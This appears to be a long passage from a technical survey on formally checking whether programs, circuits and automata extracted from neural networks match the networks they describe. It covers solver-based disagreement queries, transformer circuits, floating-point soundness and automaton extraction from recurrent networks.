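In the disagreement query, a solver searches $D$ for an input on which the extracted program and the network disagree. Any input it finds is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the two agree everywhere in $D$, even if $D$ is infinite. The solver may also run out of time, which leaves the question open. Because deciding whether the two agree is co-NP-complete, no known method avoids timeouts on every network.

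Take the network relu(2a + b), the program "if a and b are at least 0, output 2a + b; otherwise output 0", and the square on which a and b run from −1 to 1. The network has two cases and so does the program, which makes four combinations:

| Network's case | Program's case | Network's output | Program's output | Can they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b > 0 | a and b at least 0 | 2a + b | 2a + b | No |
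| 2a + b > 0 | a or b below 0 | 2a + b | 0 | Yes, for example at (1, −1) |
| 2a + b ≤ 0 | a and b at least 0 | 0 | 2a + b | No, because 2a + b can only be 0 here |
| 2a + b ≤ 0 | a or b below 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Everything is linear within each row, so linear programming can check whether the network and the program ever disagree there. The solver can return the counterexample (1, −1), where the network outputs 1 and the program outputs 0. If the inputs are sensor readings that are never negative, the combination that produced this counterexample cannot occur, and the results for the other three prove that the network and the program agree on those inputs. Larger networks have far too many combinations to list, so solvers try to rule out many of them at once.

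Some programs give no answer on some inputs, or permit several. For these, the solver looks for a pair (x, y) such that the program produces or permits y on input x but the network outputs something else. It would find no such pair for the example program without its default rule. For the looser rule "if a and b are at least 0, the output is at least 0", it might return the input (1, 1) with the output 7.

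When outputs are numbers, testers usually allow a tolerance. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) checks networks that stand in for the equations of a physical system. It searches for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than ε. In the example, the difference on the square gets arbitrarily close to 2 (when a is 1 and b is just below 0) but never reaches it, so a solver would find a counterexample for any ε below 2 and prove agreement for ε = 2.

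### Circuits and stand-ins

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies disagreement queries to circuits, which keep some of the connections between a transformer's components and set the contributions of the others to zero. The tasks are narrow. In quote closing, the circuit chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to match the one still open. In the bracket task, it chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. Only the choice between the two candidates counts as output, so a circuit and a program can agree even if the full model would give a third token a higher probability.

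If the circuit is simple enough, the solver can work on it directly. Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary, and each task had only 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six, and the solver proved that each makes the same choice as a short reference program on all 128 inputs. Somani acknowledges that running each circuit on those inputs would have shown the same thing. But the solver also proved that each choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state changes by up to 0.01, which no number of test runs could prove.

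Even at this size, the solver sometimes failed to reach an answer. When Somani retrained the model, the robustness check returned "unknown" for both tasks, with 64 of the 128 inputs unresolved in each, although no input violated the property. The cause was a component that rescales the numbers between layers. It is piecewise linear, and the proof method did not work across the boundary between two pieces. A model without that component passed the check.

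For circuits that are too hard to encode, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit and compares the program with that network. On the quote task, the synthesized program matched all the examples used to fit or select it, but the solver found a disagreement on a three-token input: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The circuit and the ReLU network both output a single quotation mark, while the program output a double one.

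The program's choice is an added behaviour. It also looks like the correct way to close the quotation, so the program seems right where the network is wrong. The program would therefore hide the network's mistake from a reader, as TREPAN's corrections did on the promoter data. The counterexample refutes only programs built from the template Somani used, and a richer template might allow a program that reproduces the mistake.

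On the bracket task, the solver proved that the program and the stand-in agree on every abstract input in a bounded set. The program matches the circuit on those inputs only if the stand-in does too, and checking that takes a separate exhaustive comparison. The quote counterexample doesn't depend on such a comparison, because the circuit itself gave a different answer from the program.

### Installing the program in the model

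Somani's largest result is for a model the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. Attention is the main obstacle to encoding it as a formula. An attention head multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input, so the formula contains products of variables. A solver cannot handle these products in a model of this size.

Somani therefore changed the model, replacing the usual attention weighting with a piecewise linear one and using a variant of the ReLU as the activation function. Further training allowed Somani to remove all 25 normalisation steps. The changes raised the model's loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.206, a fairly small increase.

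The next step was to look for circuits in the changed model. In each of three rounds, Somani selected circuits on prompts that were already in use and tested them once on fresh ones:

| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct on | Bracket circuit correct on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The first-round bracket circuit was right on all 256 selection prompts but failed on nine new ones. The later circuit that scored 512 out of 512 had 340 connections and used all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it was exact only because Somani had removed so little. That score comes from testing, and no solver has proved anything about the circuit. Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference in results probably reflects how the computation is spread across this model's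 parts.

Since neither search had produced a small exact circuit, Somani built one for the quote task. The domain is all 1,280 prompts from the last round, split evenly between the two kinds of quotation mark. Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that select where to attend based on the tokens and their positions, but kept the linear maps that carry information from the selected positions to the rest of the model.

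A model may contain a program without using it to produce its answers. In the 8,000-parameter transformer, ordinary retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the installed programs. When Somani penalised the model for not depending on the replaced heads, another head did the computation instead. A stricter training objective, combined with a program for that head, made the programs necessary for the right answers.

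The stricter objective did not work on the larger model. After retraining, the model eventually answered every prompt correctly, but removing both programs changed none of its decisions. Somani then switched off the two original heads in the original model, before any program was inserted, and it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. Most of the bypass therefore existed before retraining, which only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts.

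Somani's solution was to freeze every parameter outside the program heads and train only those heads' linear maps. These maps contribute nothing when the programs are removed, so training does not change the model without its programs and cannot create a new bypass. The old bypass remains, and the trained model without its programs still gets 1,256 prompts right.

The final circuit needs only one of the two programs. Its three connections run from the token embeddings to the first layer's block of ordinary units, from that block to the program head, and from the head to the scores of the two quotation marks. For any one prompt, the program's choice of positions and the sign of every unit's input are fixed, so the calculation reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions. The checks on all 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds, and solver search took no measurable time. An earlier encoding took about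 494 seconds to build for a single prompt, so the full list would have taken about a week.

These checks prove that the three-connection circuit in the modified model chooses the same quotation mark as the reference program on the 1,280 prompts. They don't cover the original model, whose attention heads may work quite differently from the program. They don't formally cover the whole modified model either. Somani ran that model on all 1,280 prompts and it chose correctly every time, but it would have done so on most of them without the program.

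The result also covers only the 1,280 prompts on the list. Somani preserved a counterexample that the solver had found outside them, on a synthetic input of at most three tokens. The program therefore does not correctly describe how the model closes quotations on every input.

### What other certificates cover

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies copies of layers from much larger transformers. *Prophecy* proves individual rules about a network's inner units. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) proves that two programs accept the same strings, even when the inputs can be any length.

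| Work | What it compares | Inputs covered | Size | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani | A circuit and a reference program | 1,280 listed prompts | Three connections in a GPT-2-scale model | Proof |
| Andric | Copied layers and the originals | Sets of 2 to 10 prompts | Models of up to 3 billion parameters | Measurement |
| *Prophecy* | A rule about inner units and the predicted class | A region around some training images | A small classifier of handwritten digits | Proof, for some rules |
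| Jiang and colleagues | Two programs | Strings of any length | Short programs | Proof |

Andric works with the largest models but proves the least about them, because the method only tests fidelity on recorded inputs. It takes one layer of a transformer at a time (a "block"), rewrites it in a simple format and runs it on those inputs. The certificate contains the measured errors and digital fingerprints of the files, so that anyone can repeat the measurement. In the experiments, the rewritten block typically passes if its output is within 0.01 of the original's on at least 94% of tokens and it meets a similar condition on the model's loss. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the larger set of inputs had ten prompts and 251 tokens.

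The extracted blocks are also no easier to read than the originals. Andric copied the weights directly, so the small errors come from numerical differences between two ways of running the same calculation. Measuring these errors is a useful check on the copying, but the extraction involves no simplification that could add interesting behaviour.

BlockCert does include a theorem, which Andric checked with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose that block $i$ and its copy differ by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every input, and that neither can magnify a difference between two inputs by more than a factor $L_i$. The difference between the full models is then at most

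$$\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{L-1} L_j,$$

where $L$ is the number of blocks. An error in an early block can grow in every later one, hence the product. The theorem is correct, but its first condition is about all inputs and Andric's $\varepsilon_i$ come from a few prompts. The factors are also enormous. Andric's bounds for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks are all above 100,000. If the others are similar, an error of 0.002 in the first block alone adds more than $10^{100}$ to the bound, whereas the largest difference observed anywhere in the model was about 2.

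*Prophecy* uses a solver on the network itself. It records which inner units are active for many inputs, learns a decision tree from those records, and extracts rules such as "if these units have values in these ranges, the class is 5". To prove this rule, it uses the solver Marabou to check, for each of the other nine digits, whether any input satisfies the condition but makes the network give that digit a higher score than it gives 5. The search covers only inputs whose pixels and unit values stay within the ranges found among the training images that the rule fits. If a proved rule is treated as a partial program for that region, it adds no behaviour that the network does not have.

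Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that fits 4,332 training images. The rule applies to the final layer, which has ten units, apparently one per digit. It requires the unit for 5 to be above about 2,203 and eight of the other nine to be below that. This nearly restates the network's decision, which makes the proof less impressive. A rule for the digit 2 uses the layer before. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out confusion with six of the other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

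If a proof fails, *Prophecy* shrinks the region, first to the unit values of one training example and then to that single input, where the proof is bound to succeed. A "proved" result therefore means little unless the region is also reported. The tool also extracted rules from CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, but tested these rules rather than proving them. A rule for when CLIP classifies an image correctly was right for every training image it applied to, but for only 67% of the test images.

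### Proofs about the program alone

Jiang and colleagues' programs are in C-RASP, a small language in which rules count how often a condition has held so far in a string. For instance, a program can recognise balanced brackets by counting opening and closing brackets, and checking that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. C-RASP is of interest because theoretical results connect it to the tasks that transformers can learn from short strings and still perform on longer ones.

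To compare two programs, Jiang and colleagues translate both into a language for embedded systems and use a model checker, Kind 2, to search for a string that one accepts and the other rejects. A model checker can use induction from each position in the string to the next, so a proof can cover strings of every length. No checker can succeed on every pair of C-RASP programs, because deciding whether two of them are equivalent is an undecidable problem.

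The experiments also show that a program can score well on test strings without being equivalent to the correct program. Using 1,000 labelled strings, the search found a program for balanced brackets that was right on 99.5% of the held-out strings. In a separate experiment, the checker compared each candidate with a correct program, and the search added every counterexample to its training examples. It took 21 rounds to find a program that Kind 2 could prove equivalent, with about 28 seconds spent searching and 42 checking. The same procedure succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within the 300-second time limit.

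These proofs, though, compare two programs, not a program and a trained transformer. The researchers supplied the correct program themselves. Applying the method to a transformer would first require showing that one of the programs matches the transformer, which is the original problem.

A proof about a program extracted from a real network can have the same limitation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that turns a network trained to control something into a decision tree. One example is a simplified game of Pong, in which a ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen and a paddle has to keep it from reaching the bottom. The network and the extracted tree, which had only 31 nodes, both got a perfect score over 50 games.

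The researchers then gave a solver the tree and the equations of the ball's motion, and asked it to find a starting position from which the tree loses. The solver found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not lose from that position, so the tree and the network must choose different moves at some point. The losing play is an added behaviour that perfect scores had not revealed.

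Bastani and colleagues found that they could repair the tree's failure either by adding a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer move in that region or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof covers only the tree, and the researchers write that they cannot know whether the network loses from some other position. To extend the proof to the network, they would also have to prove that the tree misses none of the network's behaviour.

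VIPER concentrates the training examples on situations where a wrong move would have serious consequences, so the tree may differ from the network where the choice matters little. This is sensible if the tree will replace the network, because the proof is then about the controller in use. It would be a mistake to keep using the network and cite the proof about the tree as evidence that the network is safe.

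Speed is a practical reason to check an extracted tree instead of a neural network. For a version of Atari Pong, calculating how much the game's state could change before the tree's move changed took under three seconds per state. For a network on the same five states, the solver Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Tools that compare two networks

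Engineers often shrink a network before using it, for example by pruning (removing weights that seem unimportant), and want to know whether the smaller network still behaves like the original. Equivalence checkers answer this with a disagreement query in which a second network takes the place of the program. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use three definitions of agreement:

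- the outputs differ by less than ε;
- the two networks choose the same class;
- they choose the same class wherever the original network's confidence is at least δ.

Two networks can have close outputs and still predict different classes. If one network scores two classes at 0.51 and 0.49 and the other scores them at 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02 but the predicted classes are different. An extracted program could therefore pass a query about scores and still add behaviour if the output of interest is the class.

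Their tool, VeryDiff, works through both networks one layer at a time and keeps bounds on the difference between them. Suppose that each network's output can lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Those two ranges alone allow a difference of 10, even if the outputs are never more than 0.1 apart on the same input. Bounds on the difference itself can show this. The table gives the number of cases in which VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved agreement:

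| Networks | Definition of agreement | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Outputs within ε | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | Outputs within ε | 352 | 175 |
| Particle jets at CERN | Same class where the original is confident | 77 | 18 |

VeryDiff was worse at finding counterexamples. On the digit networks it found 62, while α,β-CROWN found 110, probably because α,β-CROWN actively searches for inputs that break the property.

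These networks are small. The standard collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs, and the particle-jet classifiers have to be small enough to run in real time. The digit proofs also cover only slight changes to particular images. Teuber and colleagues say it is typically impossible to prove that a pruned network gives the same class as the original over large regions, because pruning always changes some of a network's behaviour. The definition based on confidence avoids this problem, but it can guarantee almost nothing. For three of the particle-jet networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the original network was at least 99.99999% confident.

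An extracted program would probably benefit less from this method than a pruned network does. A tester can rewrite a decision tree as a network and compare it with the original, but the two networks' units would not correspond, so the layer-by-layer differences would be large and uninformative. Teuber and colleagues note that VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the weights of the two networks become less similar. *SimCert* (2026) reports that even for pruned networks, researchers mostly measure the loss of accuracy by testing.

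Checks on much larger models are possible when the two calculations being compared are nearly the same. Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compare versions of one language model in two software libraries, Transformers and vLLM. Both versions have the same weights but store them and group the operations differently. The tool, Emerge, runs both and looks for intermediate results that match to within about 1%. It then tries to establish a general rule that explains each match, and uses these rules to check equivalence step by step from the inputs to the outputs.

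Emerge uses a solver to prove some of the rules, such as one about two ways of cutting a table of numbers into three equal parts. Other rules involve operations whose internals are not available to the solver, including vLLM's combined attention operation, and Emerge checks those with random tests. A result of "equivalent" can therefore rest partly on sampling. Emerge still found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers confirmed. However, it needs the two versions to produce many of the same intermediate results, and a short program extracted from a network usually won't share many with the network.

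### Real arithmetic and the network in use

A proof over real or rational numbers may not hold for the network as it runs, because rounding makes the order of operations matter. In standard 64-bit floating point, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Rounding can also make a program's output differ from its network's. Suppose the network computes relu(2a + b) and the program is "if 2a + b is at least 0, output a + b + a; otherwise output 0". The two are equal over the real numbers, so the disagreement query has no solution. But in double-precision arithmetic, with a = 1 and b = 2⁵³, the network outputs 2⁵³ + 2 and the program outputs 2⁵³. This is an added behaviour by the strict definition, though it would not count as one if the definition allowed a very small tolerance relative to the size of the outputs.

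The difference can be large. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built digit classifiers to behave differently depending on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of additions. One of them classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. The researchers ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks, and each missed some of the hidden behaviour. A network that nobody has tampered with is unlikely to change so drastically, but a proof about the real-number network cannot rule it out.

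Somani's result is less exposed to this problem than most. The scores in the exact calculation differ from those of the running model by at most about 0.00000001, and the circuit's choice stays the same when each number in its final state changes by up to 0.01. Rounding is therefore very unlikely to change any of the 1,280 decisions, although Somani does not claim a proof for every machine. When the list of cases is finite, as it is here, a tester can also run the network on the actual hardware and compare every answer, which is impossible for an infinite domain.

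Running the network may not settle the matter either, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order each time. Szász and colleagues therefore define the output of such a network as the set of all possible results for a given input. A program that always gives one result from the set adds no behaviour, but it misses the other results. To find added behaviour, the disagreement query would have to check whether the program's answer can fall outside the set. Computing the set's limits is difficult even for a long sum, and Szász and colleagues suspect the problem is NP-hard in general. They expect verifiers to need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations.

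## Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Most of the networks discussed so far take an input of fixed size. A recurrent network instead reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state, and after each symbol it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the symbol:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

A recurrent network is an acceptor if a classifier labels its final hidden state "accept" or "reject". Two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, have extra components that help them retain information over many steps.

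A finite automaton works similarly but has a limited number of states. It begins in a start state, each symbol determines its next state, and it accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Two states are enough to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, because each 1 switches the automaton to the other state and each 0 leaves the state unchanged.

In this section, $L(N)$ is the set of strings the network accepts, and $L(A)$ is the set the extracted automaton accepts. An added behaviour is a string that the automaton accepts and the network rejects, and a missed behaviour is the reverse. Only acceptances count as behaviours, because if rejections counted too, every disagreement would be both an added and a missed behaviour.

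Sequences have no length limit, so a finite test always leaves infinitely many strings unchecked. A tester could run the network on all of the roughly two million strings of 0s and 1s with up to 20 symbols and still not know what it does on longer ones. A finite test would be conclusive if the tester knew that the network behaves like an automaton with at most $m$ states. If the extracted automaton has $n$ states, any difference between the two must then show up on some string shorter than $m + n$ symbols. But testers usually have no such bound for a trained network, or only an astronomically large one.

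### Clustering the hidden states

In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and colleagues extracted automata by dividing the space of hidden states into cells and treating each cell as one state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the version that Omlin and Giles published in 1996:

1. Divide the range of each hidden value into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the whole space into cells.
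2. Start from the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state. Feed the network each possible symbol and note which cells it reaches.
3. Do the same from each new cell, using the hidden state that first reached it. That one hidden state also decides whether the cell accepts.

Other researchers replaced the grid with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which groups the hidden states the network reaches on sample strings into $k$ clusters.

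Suppose a network accepts strings of correctly matched brackets nested at most two deep, and its hidden state is a single number between 0 and 1:

| Hidden state | What the network has read | After "(" | After ")" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Every bracket is closed | 0.7 | 0.5 | Accept |
| 0.7 | One bracket is open | 0.9 | 0.1 | Reject |
| 0.9 | Two brackets are open | 0.5 | 0.7 | Reject |
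| 0.5 | An error | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reject |

With three intervals, 0.7 and 0.9 fall in the same cell. The method reaches that cell first at 0.7, so the automaton goes back to its start state after any ")". It therefore accepts "(()", which the network rejects because one bracket is still open. It also rejects "(())", which the network accepts. Merging the two values adds infinitely many behaviours, because the automaton accepts any number of opening brackets followed by one closing bracket.

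A finer grid can merge states that a coarser one kept separate. Four intervals put 0.7 and 0.9 in different cells but 0.5 and 0.7 in the same one, so the automaton treats an error as an open bracket and accepts "))". Five intervals separate all four states and give an exact automaton, but the method has no rule for stopping at five.

Merging the hidden states 0.7 and 0.9 is a mistake because the network gives different answers after reading ")" from each. Whenever a method merges two hidden states from which the network answers differently on some continuation, the automaton gives the same answer for both, so it must disagree with the network on at least one string.

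### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued in the early 1990s that such methods can find finite automata that are not there. He starts from automata theory, where two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Nearby hidden states need not meet this condition.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Two starting points 0.001 apart are 0.002 apart after one step and 0.004 after two, and within ten steps a cell of that width has spread over the whole interval. Kolen found the same behaviour in a small recurrent network with three state units. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. After 10 steps they all gave the same output, but after 17 they did not, and by 50 they had spread across the full range of states the network reaches. However small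 the cells, states that begin in the same cell eventually separate. An extraction method that follows one sample from each cell misses this separation because it records only one next state per cell.

His other argument concerns the observer, who in his example watches a dot on a spinning wheel and records at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and neighbouring runs differ in length by at most one. Taken over wheels of all speeds, these records form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because the automaton would need to count the r's without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language belongs to a still more complex class, though the wheels are the same. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* concludes that this kind of complexity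 is not an objective property of a system.

This second argument seems weaker for acceptors, because an acceptor's own classifier determines whether it accepts a string, whereas the observer of the wheel chooses what counts as an output. The accepted strings then determine the smallest automaton for them, if one exists. The sensitivity argument still applies, because a fixed grid or a fixed number of clusters may merge strings that the network later treats differently.

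Kolen allows one exception. The automaton doesn't have to match the network if an engineer uses the network only to obtain the automaton and then discards the network.

Some researchers responded by changing the network. Zeng and colleagues replaced its continuous hidden state with a step function, so that only a few states were possible. Kolen replied that efficient algorithms for learning automata already existed, and that the states cluster in such a network only because the step function forces them to. Das and Mozer instead added a clustering step to training, assuming that the network's true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights blur it.

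*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) gives the main theoretical reply. It proves that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic those of the smallest automaton for that computation. The clusters are then a property of the network rather than the observer. But the theorem assumes that the network performs a finite-state computation, which an extraction method would need to establish.

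Casey also argued that networks with noise in their hidden states can perform only finite-state computations, but acknowledged in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* that the original proof was technically incorrect. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen (1996) similarly concluded that arbitrarily small noise reduces the power of a broad class of models to that of finite automata. These results don't establish how large the automaton is or that a particular grid will find it.

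Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn to process languages that no finite automaton can handle. Without noise, such a network must disagree with every finite automaton extracted from it on infinitely many strings, because adding states to the automaton could fix any finite number of disagreements.

### Learning from counterexamples

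Weiss and colleagues use the network's answers to decide where to divide the hidden states. They use L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton from a teacher. The teacher must say whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) and whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must also give a string that it misclassifies.

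Membership queries are easy, because the network can classify the string. No practical way of answering equivalence queries exactly is known, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with an abstraction of the network, which is a rough automaton built from cells of hidden states:

1. L* proposes the smallest automaton that fits the network's answers so far.
2. The method explores the proposed automaton and the abstraction together, starting from the empty string. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton on a string it explores, that string is a counterexample.
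3. If two strings reach the same cell but different states of the proposed automaton, some continuation separates those states. The method runs the network on both strings with this continuation added.
4. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton on either one, the method returns that string to L* as a counterexample. If not, the network itself distinguishes the two strings, so the method splits the cell and starts again.

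In the bracket example, suppose L* has proposed an automaton for nesting one deep, and the abstraction uses the three-interval grid. The strings "(" and "((" reach the same cell, but the proposed automaton treats the second as an error. When ")" is added to each, the network accepts "()" and rejects "(()", as the proposed automaton does, so the method splits the cell to separate 0.7 from 0.9. In the next round, "(" and "(()" both reach 0.7 but lead to different states in the proposed automaton. Adding ")" gives "()" and "(())". The network accepts "(())" and the proposed automaton rejects it, so L* receives a true counterexample and learns an automaton for nesting two deep.

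Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified it. Weiss and colleagues also show that at least one concrete input justifies each state in the extracted automaton. This answers part of Kolen's complaint, since the researcher's choice of cells can't create states that the network's classifications don't support.

The automaton can still add behaviour. L* fills in answers for untested strings, and the abstraction may be too coarse to expose the mistakes. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the automaton and the abstraction does not prove that the automaton matches the network. To guard against stopping too early, they supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start and make the first split along about ten dimensions at once. Even so, in one experiment the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The three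 automata in that group agreed with their networks on an average of 93% of strings of length 10. If the other two agreed almost perfectly, the two-state automaton agreed with its network on only about 79%.

That case was unusual. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds from each of seven GRU networks trained on a standard set of small languages. They also trained 54 networks on random automata with five or ten states. Of these extractions, 36 finished within the 30-second limit and produced an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on.

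For a harder test, they trained two networks to recognise balanced brackets with letters scattered among them. They compared their way of finding counterexamples with random sampling, giving each 400 seconds:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with the network on its training strings | Nesting depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
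| LSTM | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

The older methods did worse. With up to 100 clusters, k-means produced automata that roughly resembled bracket matching to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings. On networks trained on random automata, Omlin and Giles's grid did not produce a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds, even with only two intervals per hidden value. The smallest of these networks had 50 hidden values, compared with 8 in the original demonstration, so its grid had 2⁵⁰ cells. The unfinished automata often had over 60,000 states and gave no answer for almost all strings of length 1,000. When they did answer, they were often more than 99% accurate. Weiss and colleagues suggest this may be because nearly every visited hidden state had its own cell.

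### Strings that a tidy automaton would hide

The method also found mistakes in networks that had seemed perfect. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

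Another LSTM was trained to recognise strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. It too scored 100% on its 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct seven-state automaton for this language. The automaton therefore agreed with the network on all 22,000 strings. The search continued, and 85 seconds later it found that the network wrongly accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

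The seven-state automaton correctly describes the intended language, but it misses this behaviour of the network. Anyone using it to understand the network would conclude that the network had learned the task. After 400 seconds, the method had produced a 118-state automaton that matched the network on every training string and on at least 99.9% of random strings at each length tested, but the search had not finished. The larger automaton is harder to read, partly because the network's behaviour is more complicated than the task.

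Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent", and extraction works worst on them. For the email network, the method took 178 seconds to propose an automaton of 134 states, whose agreement on the training strings was close to chance. The researchers suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

### Guarantees in terms of probability

Equivalence queries can also be answered with random strings, at the price of a weaker claim. Mayr and Yovine gave extracted automata a guarantee of this kind: with confidence 1 − δ, the automaton and the network disagree with probability at most ε on a string from a chosen distribution. The number of samples has to grow as L* makes more proposals, because each proposal is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck. In the standard scheme, query number $i$ uses

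$$m_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

strings. An automaton that disagrees more often than ε then passes query $i$ with probability at most $\delta/2^i$, and these probabilities add up to no more than δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first query takes 369 strings and the tenth takes 993.

As with any sampling bound, the guarantee holds only for the distribution the strings were sampled from. This limitation is worse for strings, because no distribution can give equal probability to infinitely many of them. If the sampler stops with probability 5% before each new symbol, fewer than 1% of its strings have 90 symbols or more. An automaton could therefore be wrong on every string that long and still meet the 1% guarantee.

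Even among short strings, the guarantee may cover little of the behaviour that matters. The bracket networks used an alphabet of 28 symbols, so a random six-symbol string is "((()))" about once in 482 million draws. An automaton that handles only two levels of nesting would easily pass a test that allows 1% error on uniformly random strings.

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) report that a later method by Weiss and colleagues also used sampling. That method extracts automata that assign probabilities to strings, and its guarantee is for a relaxed notion of equivalence.

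### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a method that goes beyond a list of states and writes the transitions between them as formulas in a short Python program. Their 62 tasks turn one or two lists of whole numbers or bits, of length 10 or 20, into a new list. MIPS works in four stages:

1. It searches for a very small recurrent network that does the task with 100% accuracy on a test batch of 65,536 samples.
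2. It simplifies the weights without intending to change the network's behaviour. For example, it changes the coordinates of the hidden state so that its dimensions interact less, and rounds weights within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It looks for discrete structure in the hidden states. They may form $2^b$ clusters, which stand for $b$ bits, or lie on a regular lattice, which stands for whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2.
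4. It records how these bits or numbers change in a lookup table, searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and puts the formula into a Python loop.

The program for adding two binary numbers keeps one bit for the output and one for the carry. It adds the way people are taught in school, setting the new carry to 1 if at least two of the three bits (the old carry and the two input bits) are 1.

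MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model, solved 30 when given examples of each task, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures were failures of extraction. In some cases the network was close to a finite-state machine, but noise put a few wrong numbers in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. Other networks, such as those that find the most common number so far, stored information in continuous values, which cannot be reduced to a finite list of states.

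A task counted as solved if the program did it with 100% accuracy, so the test compared the program with the task rather than with the network. The program and the network agreed on the test data because both were right, but the network could still fail on inputs outside its test batch. A program that handled those inputs correctly would pass without revealing the network's failure, as the seven-state automaton did. The formulas also produce outputs for combinations of hidden values that never occurred in the data, and nobody checked those outputs against the network.

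Michaud and colleagues translated one program, the binary adder, by hand into Dafny, a language for writing programs with machine-checked proofs. They proved that it correctly adds any two 10-bit numbers, but the proof does not cover the network. Running the network on all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) pairs of 10-bit numbers would have shown whether the program adds behaviour the network lacks. A test batch covers at most a sixteenth of those pairs.

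Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extend this kind of extraction to a specially designed transformer.

### What no checker can decide

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that comparing two deterministic automata takes polynomial time. Comparing an automaton with a recurrent network is much harder, and impossible in general in an idealised setting.

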